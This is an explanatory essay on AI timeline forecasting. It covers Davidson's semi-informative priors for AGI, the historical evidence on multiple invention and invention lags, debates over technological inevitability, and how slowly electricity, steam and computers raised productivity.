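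Davidson also considers how often any technology has transformed work and society. He assumes that this has happened twice and that the chance of it happening in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one possible cause of the next transformation, so he treats the resulting figure of 1/130 as an upper bound on AGI's annual chance. Two cases are a very small sample, and he concedes that perhaps no past development has had an impact comparable to AGI's.

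The best data concern mathematics. AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures remain open, without deliberately choosing hard ones, and found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. If that chance stayed constant, mathematicians would solve half of the conjectures in about 118 years. A conjecture usually has a clear statement and a recognisable solution, which makes the waiting time easier to measure than for most technologies. But Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI, and considers conjectures the least informative of the four classes.

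He therefore has weak data on the most relevant class and his best data on the least relevant one. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and says someone could reasonably choose numbers that differ from his by a factor of three or more. He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

Readers can easily confuse Davidson's first-trial probability with his final forecast. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, gives the first-trial probability as 4% in its guide *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). The correct figure is 1/300, or 0.33%, and 4% is roughly the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.

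### Working out the chance by 2036

With one virtual success, the calculation is short. After n failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). The chance that the one after it fails is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When we multiply these fractions, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

From 1956 to the end of 2020 there were 64 failures, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. With N equal to 300, the chance is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

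If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 years of failure, and the chance of success in the ten years left will be 10/379, or 2.6%. Nearly all of this drop comes from the shorter time remaining. At the end of 2020, the chance of AGI within ten years was 10/373, or 2.7%, so six more years of failure hardly change the chance of success within a decade.

The table compares different first-trial probabilities, with a 1956 start and one virtual success throughout. The top row is Laplace's rule.

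| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, given no AGI by the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, given no AGI by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Researchers' long failure to build AGI is weaker evidence that it is far off than people sometimes claim. In Davidson's calculation, the failures are strong evidence against a very optimistic forecast from 1956, but they can't justify a forecast as low as 1%. To arrive at 1%, a forecaster must have believed before the research began that AGI would probably take many centuries.

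### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, because a year in which thousands of people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done on AI so far, measured in researcher-years.

Davidson uses percentages because he is uncertain even about the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will require. He also relies on a standard economic model in which the rate of technological improvement is proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by some power of the current level of technology. If that power is less than one, as evidence from twentieth-century research suggests, each 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. Davidson assumes that each 1% increase has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

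The number of trials per year then depends on how fast the field grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson takes this as typical. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over two decades. At those rates, a year of AI research counts as about 2.5 trials, compared with one for a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as 160 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 count as another 40. With N still equal to 300, the calculated probability of success by 2036 is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

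Faster growth adds failures as well as future chances to succeed. The estimate still rises because, at a first-trial probability of 1/300, the extra failures lower it only slightly. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026 and the same growth continues, the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 5%.

Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. To compare computing power with research, he uses OpenAI's finding that, over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet by a factor of 44, or about five and a half doublings of efficiency. Total AI research roughly doubled in that time, so in his central case he treats five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research.

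In a typical field, total research doubles about every 16 years, so a doubling of computing power counts as a little over three ordinary years and a tenfold increase as about 11. By this measure, the increase from the computing one dollar bought in 1956 to the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 counts as about 193 years of failure. Davidson cautiously assumes that by 2036 computing will be a hundred times cheaper and the largest training run will cost $100 million, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3. That would add about 37 ordinary years, and the chance of AGI would be 37/(299 + 193 + 37), or 7%. If the largest run costs $100 billion instead, he gets 13%.

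He also tries estimates based on biology, such as the computation in a human brain over thirty years or in the whole evolution of animals with nervous systems. These give higher figures, partly because in some of them he starts counting only from when training runs became large enough to be comparable with a brain. His average across all the computing methods is 15%.

Davidson combines the three kinds of trial by giving each a 30% weight, with the remaining 10% on the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then lowers the weight of the versions that gave the highest probability of AGI by 2020. This produces a probability of about 8% for AGI by 2036. His low estimate of 1% starts from 1/1,000 and leaves out computing power. His high estimate of 18% starts from 1/100, assumes rapid growth, and mostly begins counting around 2000 or later, which removes most of the failures. When he also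 assumes no AGI by 2025, his central estimate falls to 4.6%.

Computing used in training has since grown faster than his cautious assumption. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations in training, and the assumption implies about 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2036. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at several times 10<sup>26</sup>, so developers achieved in about five years nearly all the growth he had assumed for sixteen.

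Someone who in 2021 had foreseen this growth in computing power should have given AGI a higher chance of arriving soon. But if AGI has not arrived by the time training runs reach the cautious 2036 level, those 37 ordinary years count as failures. On his central inputs, each further tenfold increase then has only about a 2% chance of producing AGI. A thousandfold increase by 2036, which would match his $100 billion assumption, has about a 6% chance of producing it. Developers who increase computing power quickly also use up these chances quickly, so the forecast now depends heavily on whether they can keep up the pace.

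### Goals that nobody has reached

The eleven cases with a median of 75 years are all successes. A list of completed projects makes the typical wait look too short, because it leaves out goals that people abandoned or are still pursuing.

Fusion power meets Davidson's definition of a feasible goal about as well as any technology could. Physicists began serious work on controlled fusion in the early 1950s. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California released more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel, though far less than the lasers drew from the grid. After about 75 years of work, no power station runs on fusion yet. The median success on Davidson's list took that long to achieve.

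Molecular nanotechnology, which aims to build machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, is a less certain member of the class. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, but no one has built such a machine. Prominent chemists have disputed whether such a machine is possible, and the field has never had a research effort comparable to that on fusion. Davidson counts a year as a trial only if people make a sustained effort in it, so the forty years since Drexler's book may contain few trials.

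Neither goal has failed for good. A fair count would include such unfinished cases alongside the successes, and would record fusion as taking at least 75 years. Davidson acknowledges the bias in his list and says that his conservative estimate tries to correct for it. Using the figure of 1/300 means assuming that three such goals miss a hundred-year deadline for every one that meets it. This is a substantial correction, but nobody knows whether it is the right size. Davidson suggests that researchers list goals as central to their fields as AGI is to AI, and count how many have been reached.

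Fusion also shows how much the method leaves out. With a 1951 start and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of a fusion power station by 2036, given none by the end of 2026, is 10/384, or 2.6%, the same as for AGI. An engineer who knows how present reactors perform, what they cost and which problems remain would adjust that figure. Someone who has seen what current AI systems can do has just as much reason to adjust the figure for AGI.

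Reviewers of the report suggested less favorable comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Davidson replies that these goals call for different inputs, because people have pursued some of them for much longer and no serious field now has them as a central aim. Some may also be impossible, whereas human beings show that general intelligence can exist.

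Adding some chance that AGI is impossible lowers his estimates only moderately. If a forecaster starts with a 20% weight on impossibility and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. The effect is much larger for an early optimist who started with a first-trial probability of 1/10. They should have raised the weight on impossibility from 20% to 67% by 2020, because they would have expected AGI long before then if it were possible.

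### Is research a series of independent trials?

Davidson's basic model treats years of AGI research like throws of dice, each unaffected by the ones before, but researchers build on earlier work. The model also makes its first year, 1957, the most likely one for AGI to arrive, although AGI could hardly have arrived then. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong called the method "useless", objecting that there is no clear-cut "first trial" for AGI and no sensible probability to attach to it.

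Davidson's partial answer to this is that a forecaster can first decide how likely success is over a longer period, say 10% in the first twenty years, and then work out the first-trial probability that fits. Whether the trials are years or months then makes almost no difference. But the only support for the 10% is the same loose set of comparisons.

He answers the objection about earlier work by building models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. To compare them fairly with the basic model, he gives them the same chance of success in the first hundred years. Success then becomes much less likely in the early years and more likely in the later ones. With his central inputs, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. Models in which the achievements must come in a fixed order give similar results. From this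 he argues that other reasonable models would change his answer by less than a factor of two, though he admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

The estimate is still reasonable because the person in isolation doesn't know how many achievements are missing, and there may be only one. Suppose each missing achievement had a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, the figure from Laplace's rule. If the person learned that two were missing, and their chances were independent, the chance of getting both by then would be 4%. For three, it would be 0.8%. Someone who is sure that AI still lacks several unrelated abilities therefore has good reason to choose a probability well below Davidson's estimate.

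However, this result depends mostly on the assumption that the achievements are independent. In this model, if AGI needed a thousand achievements and researchers had completed 997 of them, their success would not change the estimate for the last three. In practice, a method that solves one problem in AI often helps with others, so the small numbers can be just as misleading as the large ones.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by contrasting two kinds of mathematical paper. The ideal kind states its assumptions and conclusions clearly in the abstract and introduction, so a reader who trusts the authors can skip the rest. The other kind scatters its key assumptions throughout, so readers have to search for them.

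Davidson's published summary lists his four inputs and the weights he gives to each kind of trial, but readers have to look beyond it to learn that the 8% estimate from counting researchers assumes normal growth is 4.3%. If normal growth were twice as fast, that estimate would fall to about 5%. The central computing estimate similarly depends on one comparison from image recognition. Davidson encourages readers to enter their own values in an online tool, which shows how much each choice affects the result but doesn't help them decide which values are right.

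A more informative test would be to collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, apply Davidson's method to them, and check whether its probabilities were well calibrated. Davidson would like to run this test but leaves it for future research, so the method has no track record.

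## Do inventions appear as soon as they become possible?

Davidson starts counting when people begin serious work on a goal, but they may begin long before anyone could succeed. Inventors wanted to fly for centuries before they had an engine light enough to lift a person. The invention lag is instead the time between an invention becoming technically possible and someone first making it. If this lag is usually short, a forecaster should focus more on when the necessary materials, tools and knowledge will exist than on who will combine them.

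Some researchers directly estimate the lag between when an invention became possible and when it appeared. Others count cases of multiple invention, in which different people independently make the same thing at about the same time. If several people were close to making an invention, its date depended less on any one of them.

### Inventions made more than once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. On the same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical device. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in science and technology of people independently making the same discovery or invention, and wrote that the list "could be extended considerably" (quoted in Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*). In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton found 261. He argued that multiple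 discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. He also noted that scholars had been independently discovering this pattern since the early nineteenth century.

The lists have kept growing, but they overlap. Kelly's *Convergence* (2010) cites 1,546 cases collected by the psychologist Dean Simonton, who merged Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others.

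In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley examined famous inventions and found rivals to Samuel Morse on the telegraph, Robert Fulton on the steamboat and Alexander Graham Bell on the telephone. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit within months of each other, and Noyce thought someone else would soon have done it if his company hadn't. Many of the inventions that did have a single source began as accidents. Charles Goodyear, for example, learned how to harden rubber from a batch left on a stove. The only deliberate invention Lemley found with no close rival was Chester Carlson's photocopier.

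John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed Lemley's facts about Edison, Watt, the Wright brothers and others in *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011). Lemley had credited the incandescent light bulb to two Americans, Sawyer and Man. His critics replied on IPWatchdog, a patent-law website, that a court had found Sawyer and Man's patent invalid and that their lamps lasted only a few hours. Lemley defended his paper in *Lemley Responds* (2011) and objected to the critics' personal attacks.

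The critics' point weakens the case for Sawyer and Man, but Edison had a stronger rival in Joseph Swan, who sued him in England and won. A bigger problem is that Lemley's conclusion covers both cases where several people made the same thing at once and cases where one person improved on a long series of earlier devices. Both kinds count against the idea of the lone genius, but only the first kind shows that someone else was about to make the same advance.

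### Why the estimated rates differ so much

A list of coincidences shows that multiple invention happens, but not how often, because it leaves out inventions that had only one inventor. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, therefore looked for studies that began with a whole population of papers or patents. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, selected about 190 inventions from between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), and searched for other inventors of each.

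Potter counts an earlier description of an invention only if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For example, Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, about two decades before Bell Labs built one. He probably never made it, and he almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of the time, but Potter counts the transistor as a multiple because Lilienfeld also had the idea. Potter also counts serious attempts that failed, and separately reports the cases where at least two people succeeded or came close. The table compares his results with the figures that Clancy collected or calculated.

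| What the researchers examined | What counted as a repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 190 historic inventions, 1800–1970 | Any plausible parallel idea or attempt | 55% |
| The same inventions | At least two successes or near-successes | 38% |
| Projects of 1,947 academics, 1966 | Another researcher got there first | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams worked on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
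| US patents, from decisions of 1998–2014 | The patent office ruled on competing claims | 0.02% |
| US patents issued 1999–2007 | A later application failed because of the patent | at most about 8% in a decade |

Much of the gap comes from what the researchers sampled. Potter chose inventions that changed history, while most patents cover something minor that few other people would have tried to invent. Scientists crowd towards important problems. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

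How often researchers are beaten to a result also depends on whether we count by career or by project. In the 1966 survey, 63% of the academics said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumed that these projects were half finished on average, and doubled the figure to about 2.5%. The two answers are consistent, because someone with a 2.5% risk on each project has about a 64% chance of being beaten at least once in forty projects.

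The lowest figure comes from a legal procedure that detects very few repeat inventions. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Clancy found 1,329 decisions over 17 years, compared with about 6.3 million patents. But an inventor who learned that a rival had already patented the idea would usually have given up without applying, and so would not appear in these records. According to INSEAD Knowledge, scientific institutions can let several teams share credit for a discovery, but this isn't true of technological inventions.

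Clancy's 8% comes from a different set of patent records. Examiners later used about 14% of the patents in one large sample as grounds for rejecting someone else's application for lack of novelty. He estimated that at most 57% of such rejections ended the application, and 57% of 14% is about 8%. This may be too low, because it also leaves out people who gave up after a patent search, or too high, because some of the rejected applicants had adapted an existing invention. Lemley cites evidence that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. Few patents lead to lawsuits, so we can't infer from this how common independent invention is among patents in general.

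Parallel inventors may also have influenced each other. Potter excluded plainly derivative work, such as the process for hardening rubber that Thomas Hancock began developing only after studying a sample of Goodyear's, but he admits that he often couldn't be sure whether an invention was derivative. *The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) studied engineers from competing firms who were developing mobile-phone standards. Similar inventions became up to about five times as likely when the engineers met in person to discuss their ideas. If two engineers have the same idea after the same meeting, it might still have appeared if one of them had never worked on the problem, but both might have missed it without the meeting.

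### Would someone else have found it?

For forecasting, we need to know how soon someone else would have made an invention if its inventor had not. Clancy estimates this roughly by assuming that the chance of someone else making a discovery is the same each year. If that chance is 2 to 3%, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else will make the discovery within 20 years. If it is 10%, which he thinks possible for an important idea, the 20-year figure falls to 12%. He concludes that the main lines of science and technology would develop much the same without any particular person, but that the smaller developments that follow from them would not.

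Even if someone else had a 10% chance of making the discovery each year, it would take nearly seven years for the chance that it had been made to reach 50%. Historians of technology can ignore a delay that long, but it could determine whether an AI forecast is right.

Periods when researchers could not read each other's work give a more direct test. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the two sides' research topics grew further apart each year. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on similar problems. These cases show that capable people can go decades without making a discovery that is within their reach. The discoveries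 missed in this way may be mostly minor ones, since Clancy notes that the sudden arrival of Soviet work had no clear large effect on the quality of mathematics.

Clancy thinks progress is most fragile when an idea's importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for it. Potter's list includes some inventions of this kind, and he still found that a high share of the list was invented independently by more than one person. He calls this weak evidence because he did not separate these inventions from the rest.

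### How late are inventions?

Several people can make the same invention at once even if it was possible earlier. Lemley quotes the economist Jacob Schmookler's view that the timing of the automobile depended more on economic and social changes than on technology. If so, the many early car makers show that people responded quickly to demand, not that they built cars as soon as they could.

In 2026 Potter used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to check whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). He was extending a list by the writer Jason Crawford of inventions that might have come late, including the wheel, the steam engine and the bicycle. For most of the inventions Potter examined, the answer was no, so most useful technologies seem to arrive quite soon after they become possible.

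Marginal Revolution's example of an invention that appeared soon after it became possible is the airplane. Powered flight needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, and such engines appeared around 1880. This made the late 1880s the earliest feasible date, about fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew. On this estimate, engines had been good enough for more than a decade when Newcomb wrote in 1901 that flight might need a new metal or a new force.

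But the lag depends on what counts as an input. According to the history that Lemley follows, designers had settled on the basic arrangement of wings, body and tail by 1899. The Wrights' main addition was a way to control the aircraft by twisting the wings and turning the rudder together. If knowing how to do this was part of the invention, the Wrights were about fifteen years late, but if it was an input, there was almost no lag, because flight became possible only when they worked it out.

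The maser, the forerunner of the laser, seems to have arrived long after it became possible. It amplifies microwaves through a process that Albert Einstein proposed in 1916, in which a passing wave causes an atom or molecule to give up energy as more of the same radiation. In 1951 Charles Townes realised that the right collection of molecules could generate radiation by itself inside a resonating cavity, like those used in radar. The American Institute of Physics recounts that he gave the problem to two younger colleagues, Herbert Zeiger and James Gordon, and they had a working device by 1954, which was 38 years after Einstein's proposal.

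In *Einstein, masers, and lasers*, Siegman (2006) doubts that "Why did it take so long?" is the most interesting question about the gap between Einstein's 1916 work and the maser. He asks whether Einstein, or any physicist of 1916, would have known about amplifiers, feedback or the idea of strengthening a wave while keeping its form. If the maser required these ideas and physicists did not yet have them, it was not possible in 1916. Counting from the radar equipment of the Second World War instead would reduce the lag to about ten years.

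Feasibility dates like these are judgements, and nobody can rerun history to test them. Marginal Revolution notes that some inventions seemed late only until someone identified a missing precursor. Researchers who keep looking will tend to find more precursors and so estimate shorter lags. An AI model makes it practical to assess many inventions in the same way, but it was trained on histories that explain why each invention came when it did, so it may be too likely to treat the actual date as the earliest possible one.

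Like Davidson's list of successes, the sample leaves out whatever people have not yet achieved. If a device became possible in 1950 and nobody thinks of it until 2050, a study in 2026 would miss its hundred-year lag. The effect is strongest for inventions that became possible recently.

### What short lags would mean for AI

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, draw the strongest conclusion from this evidence, arguing that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They conclude that AI that fully replaces human workers is inevitable because it will be far more competitive than AI that only assists them, and that a company that refuses to build it leaves the work to others. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply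 for jobs there.

People who think inventions appear as soon as they become possible mainly cite multiple invention and the similarity of societies that developed separately. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farming, cities laid out on grids, tax officials and standing armies, although their civilisations had developed separately for over 10,000 years. But these similarities took thousands of years to emerge, while mathematicians separated for a few decades by the Cold War made different discoveries, so we can't use the similarities to predict whether a technology will arrive in 2030 or 2060.

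In an example from AI, Barnett and his co-authors also infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a system like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This two-year lag suggests that forecasters should watch the supply of computing power more closely than any one laboratory's plans. However, this is a single case, and OpenAI already knew roughly what to do with the extra computing power. Nobody knows everything that AGI requires. It could follow soon after the chips if it needs only more computing power, but it could take a long time if it needs an idea whose importance nobody has recognised.

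Computing power also depends on human choices. Chip makers expand production because investors and AI companies pay them to, and governments can restrict where chips go. So even if inventions appear soon after their inputs do, people can still affect the date by changing how fast the inputs arrive.

If the evidence on important inventions applies to AI, losing one laboratory should matter less when more laboratories are pursuing the same goal. As a hypothetical example, if rivals had a 50% chance each year of making an advance that one laboratory had abandoned, the chance of a delay longer than a year would also be 50%. This assumes that the rivals don't stop too. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an agreement that slowed all the laboratories, and multiple invention is not evidence about how long such an agreement would last.

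### Technologies that people held back

People have turned away from some technologies, which suggests that technologies aren't inevitable. Barnett and colleagues say Americans could nearly give up on nuclear power because coal, gas and other sources did much the same job. Rising costs also made it easier to abandon. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning is a real counterexample, but point out that it has been possible for only about a generation and would take decades or longer to give any country an advantage.

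They think AI is more like nuclear weapons, which many countries built because nothing else could replace them. They also cite failed attempts to control technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. They conclude that governments can't prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, although they may be able to delay it or regulate its use.

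This conclusion is hard to test, because anyone can explain a successful ban by saying that the technology's advantages were too small or too slow to appear. The essay also understates the importance of the delays it concedes. An inevitable technology can still arrive thirty years later than it might have, and most disagreements about AI forecasts concern periods of that length or less.

Patent law may already have caused such delays. Lemley says the Wright brothers' lawsuits held back other designers' better airplanes for over a decade, until the American government made aircraft companies share their patents during the First World War. Howells and Katznelson dispute his account of the Wrights. If Lemley is right, courts and governments changed the pace of a valuable technology that many people were competing to develop.

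Several writers answered Mechanize directly. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can still choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. *Human Agency at Stake* discusses another critic's view that technological paths diverge because of historical accidents. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts a form of technological determinism but doubts that the result would be good. He warns that governments that no longer need their citizens' labour would have little reason to treat them well.

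The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the essay ignores the possibility of better coordination. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he grants that humanity is not very coordinated today, but argues that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which of the possible technologies to develop. The evidence on multiple invention can't settle this, because nearly all of it comes from inventors whom nobody was trying to stop. It doesn't show what would happen if people agreed to hold back.

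## How long do new technologies take to change the economy?

An invention that appears as soon as it becomes possible can still take decades to affect how much an economy produces. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David thought the history of electricity could explain this. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) argued that factories had also taken decades to benefit from electric power.

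The puzzle was mainly about growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Economists treat it as a rough measure of technical progress. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) puts this growth in the United States at about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 and only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, when computers were spreading.

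### Electricity in the factory

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, and at about the same time manufacturers began using electric motors to drive machinery. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) explains that a typical factory then had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

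At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Engineers then developed group drive, which divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. The next step was unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor.

Unit drive let owners redesign the factory. Without heavy shafts overhead, they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved steadily through the plant. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), these advantages went well beyond the savings in energy.

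The table combines David's and Wright's figures for the spread of electric motors with Devine's index of productivity in American manufacturing (1879 = 100).

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

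Between 1899 and 1919, electricity went from a minor source of power to the main one, but output per hour rose by only about 1.2% a year. In the next decade, it rose by 5.6% a year. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause must have been something that most manufacturers shared.

Factory owners who waited to switch from steam to electricity may have had good reasons. In the early 1890s, large steam engines were still cheaper to run than electric motors, and a factory built around shafts could remain usable for decades. Electricity prices fell substantially after about 1914, when large power stations began to supply whole regions. High investment in the 1920s then let firms build new plants designed for electricity.

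David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to rising wages as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the restrictive laws that followed it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour more efficiently, and they became more selective in hiring. The surge might have been smaller or later if labour had stayed cheap.

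The evidence also comes mostly from whole industries. The records of individual factories in the American manufacturing census no longer exist, so *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) assembled new data on manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Industry averages can show that productivity rose where electric motors spread, but they can't easily show how much a particular factory gained by installing them.

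### Did computers follow the same path?

Some economists objected that computers had spread too fast for the comparison to be useful. David agreed that computers had spread faster on the broadest measure. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of the power used for machinery in manufacturing. Computers took about 18 years to make a similar rise as a share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment, although David had to extrapolate the last few years.

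He thought it fairer to count only the motors that drove tools and machines on the factory floor, because these had the largest effect on productivity. Their share of power capacity grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, almost the same as the 26.4% a year he estimated for computers between 1979 and 1997. The close match depends on his choice of measure and dates. It shows that the early spread of computers was not obviously too fast for the comparison, but it does not show that their later effects would follow the same timetable.

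Computers also resembled early electric motors in how businesses used them. David observed that organisations tended to begin with whatever was easiest, such as producing better-looking documents, and left most of their routines unchanged. Some benefits, such as being able to book a flight at any hour, hardly appeared in the output statistics. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, productivity can even seem to fall at first, because businesses spend money on learning and new equipment before they get more output.

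By the end of the 1990s, American output per hour was growing by about 2% a year again. David had expected a recovery but warned that it was not guaranteed. Productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, so computers did not bring the decades of rapid growth that followed the electrification of factories.

### Steam, and the record across countries

Steam power took longer still. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Nicholas Crafts estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that until 1830 steam added no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker. He put its peak contribution at about 0.4 points a year, between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after the patent. Early engines burned so much coal that water power remained competitive for many uses, and the largest gains came with high-pressure engines, railways and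 steamships.

Crafts's comparison also makes Solow's paradox less puzzling. He found that computers added more to American growth before the mid-1990s than steam had ever added to British growth. People who saw little effect from computers may have expected more than any earlier technology had delivered so early.

Steam and electricity are famous cases that historians study because they changed so much. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers a broader sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. The lag was around 120 years for steam and motor ships but only about 15 for personal computers. It was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, a trend that began long before the digital age.

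These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how long most people there take to start using it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the delay between new technologies reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones had shrunk, while the gap in how intensively the two groups used them had widened. A forecaster could therefore use the trend in arrival times to predict that AI would reach most countries almost at once, as chatbots largely did. The trend is much weaker evidence of how soon AI will change what those countries produce.

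### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades

The most prominent argument about AI based on this history is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will depend on people and institutions, as those of earlier technologies did, and will probably take decades. They still expect AI to transform the economy eventually.

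They begin by separating the invention of AI methods from the development of applications, and both from adoption and diffusion. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan illustrates these stages with programming. Large language models are the method, and a code editor built on one is the application. Early adoption begins when individuals use such tools to make simple apps. Society adapts more fully when, for instance, extremely personalised software becomes common. A sudden advance in methods affects the economy only after the later stages, each of which has its own speed limits.

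Safety is one of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as whether someone is likely to commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old techniques. They also describe a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor already suspected an infection.

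The sepsis case shows why a hospital should test such a tool slowly. The survey of 50 uses is weaker evidence, because an organisation might keep an old technique even if safety were not a concern, simply because a complicated one predicts people's behaviour no better.

Organisations also need time to change their habits, retrain staff and reorganise work, as factory owners did. Developers need time to build applications too. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because engineers could not let them learn by crashing. Much of what employees know is also unwritten, so an AI system can't learn it just by reading.

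Narayanan and Kapoor distrust test scores as a guide to AI's economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. The legal profession would change most if AI could do work such as preparing a case, which has no single correct answer and is much harder to test.

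They conclude that AI will affect different industries at different times, even if its methods improve arbitrarily fast. As AI makes some tasks cheap, they expect people to move to tasks it can't yet do. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

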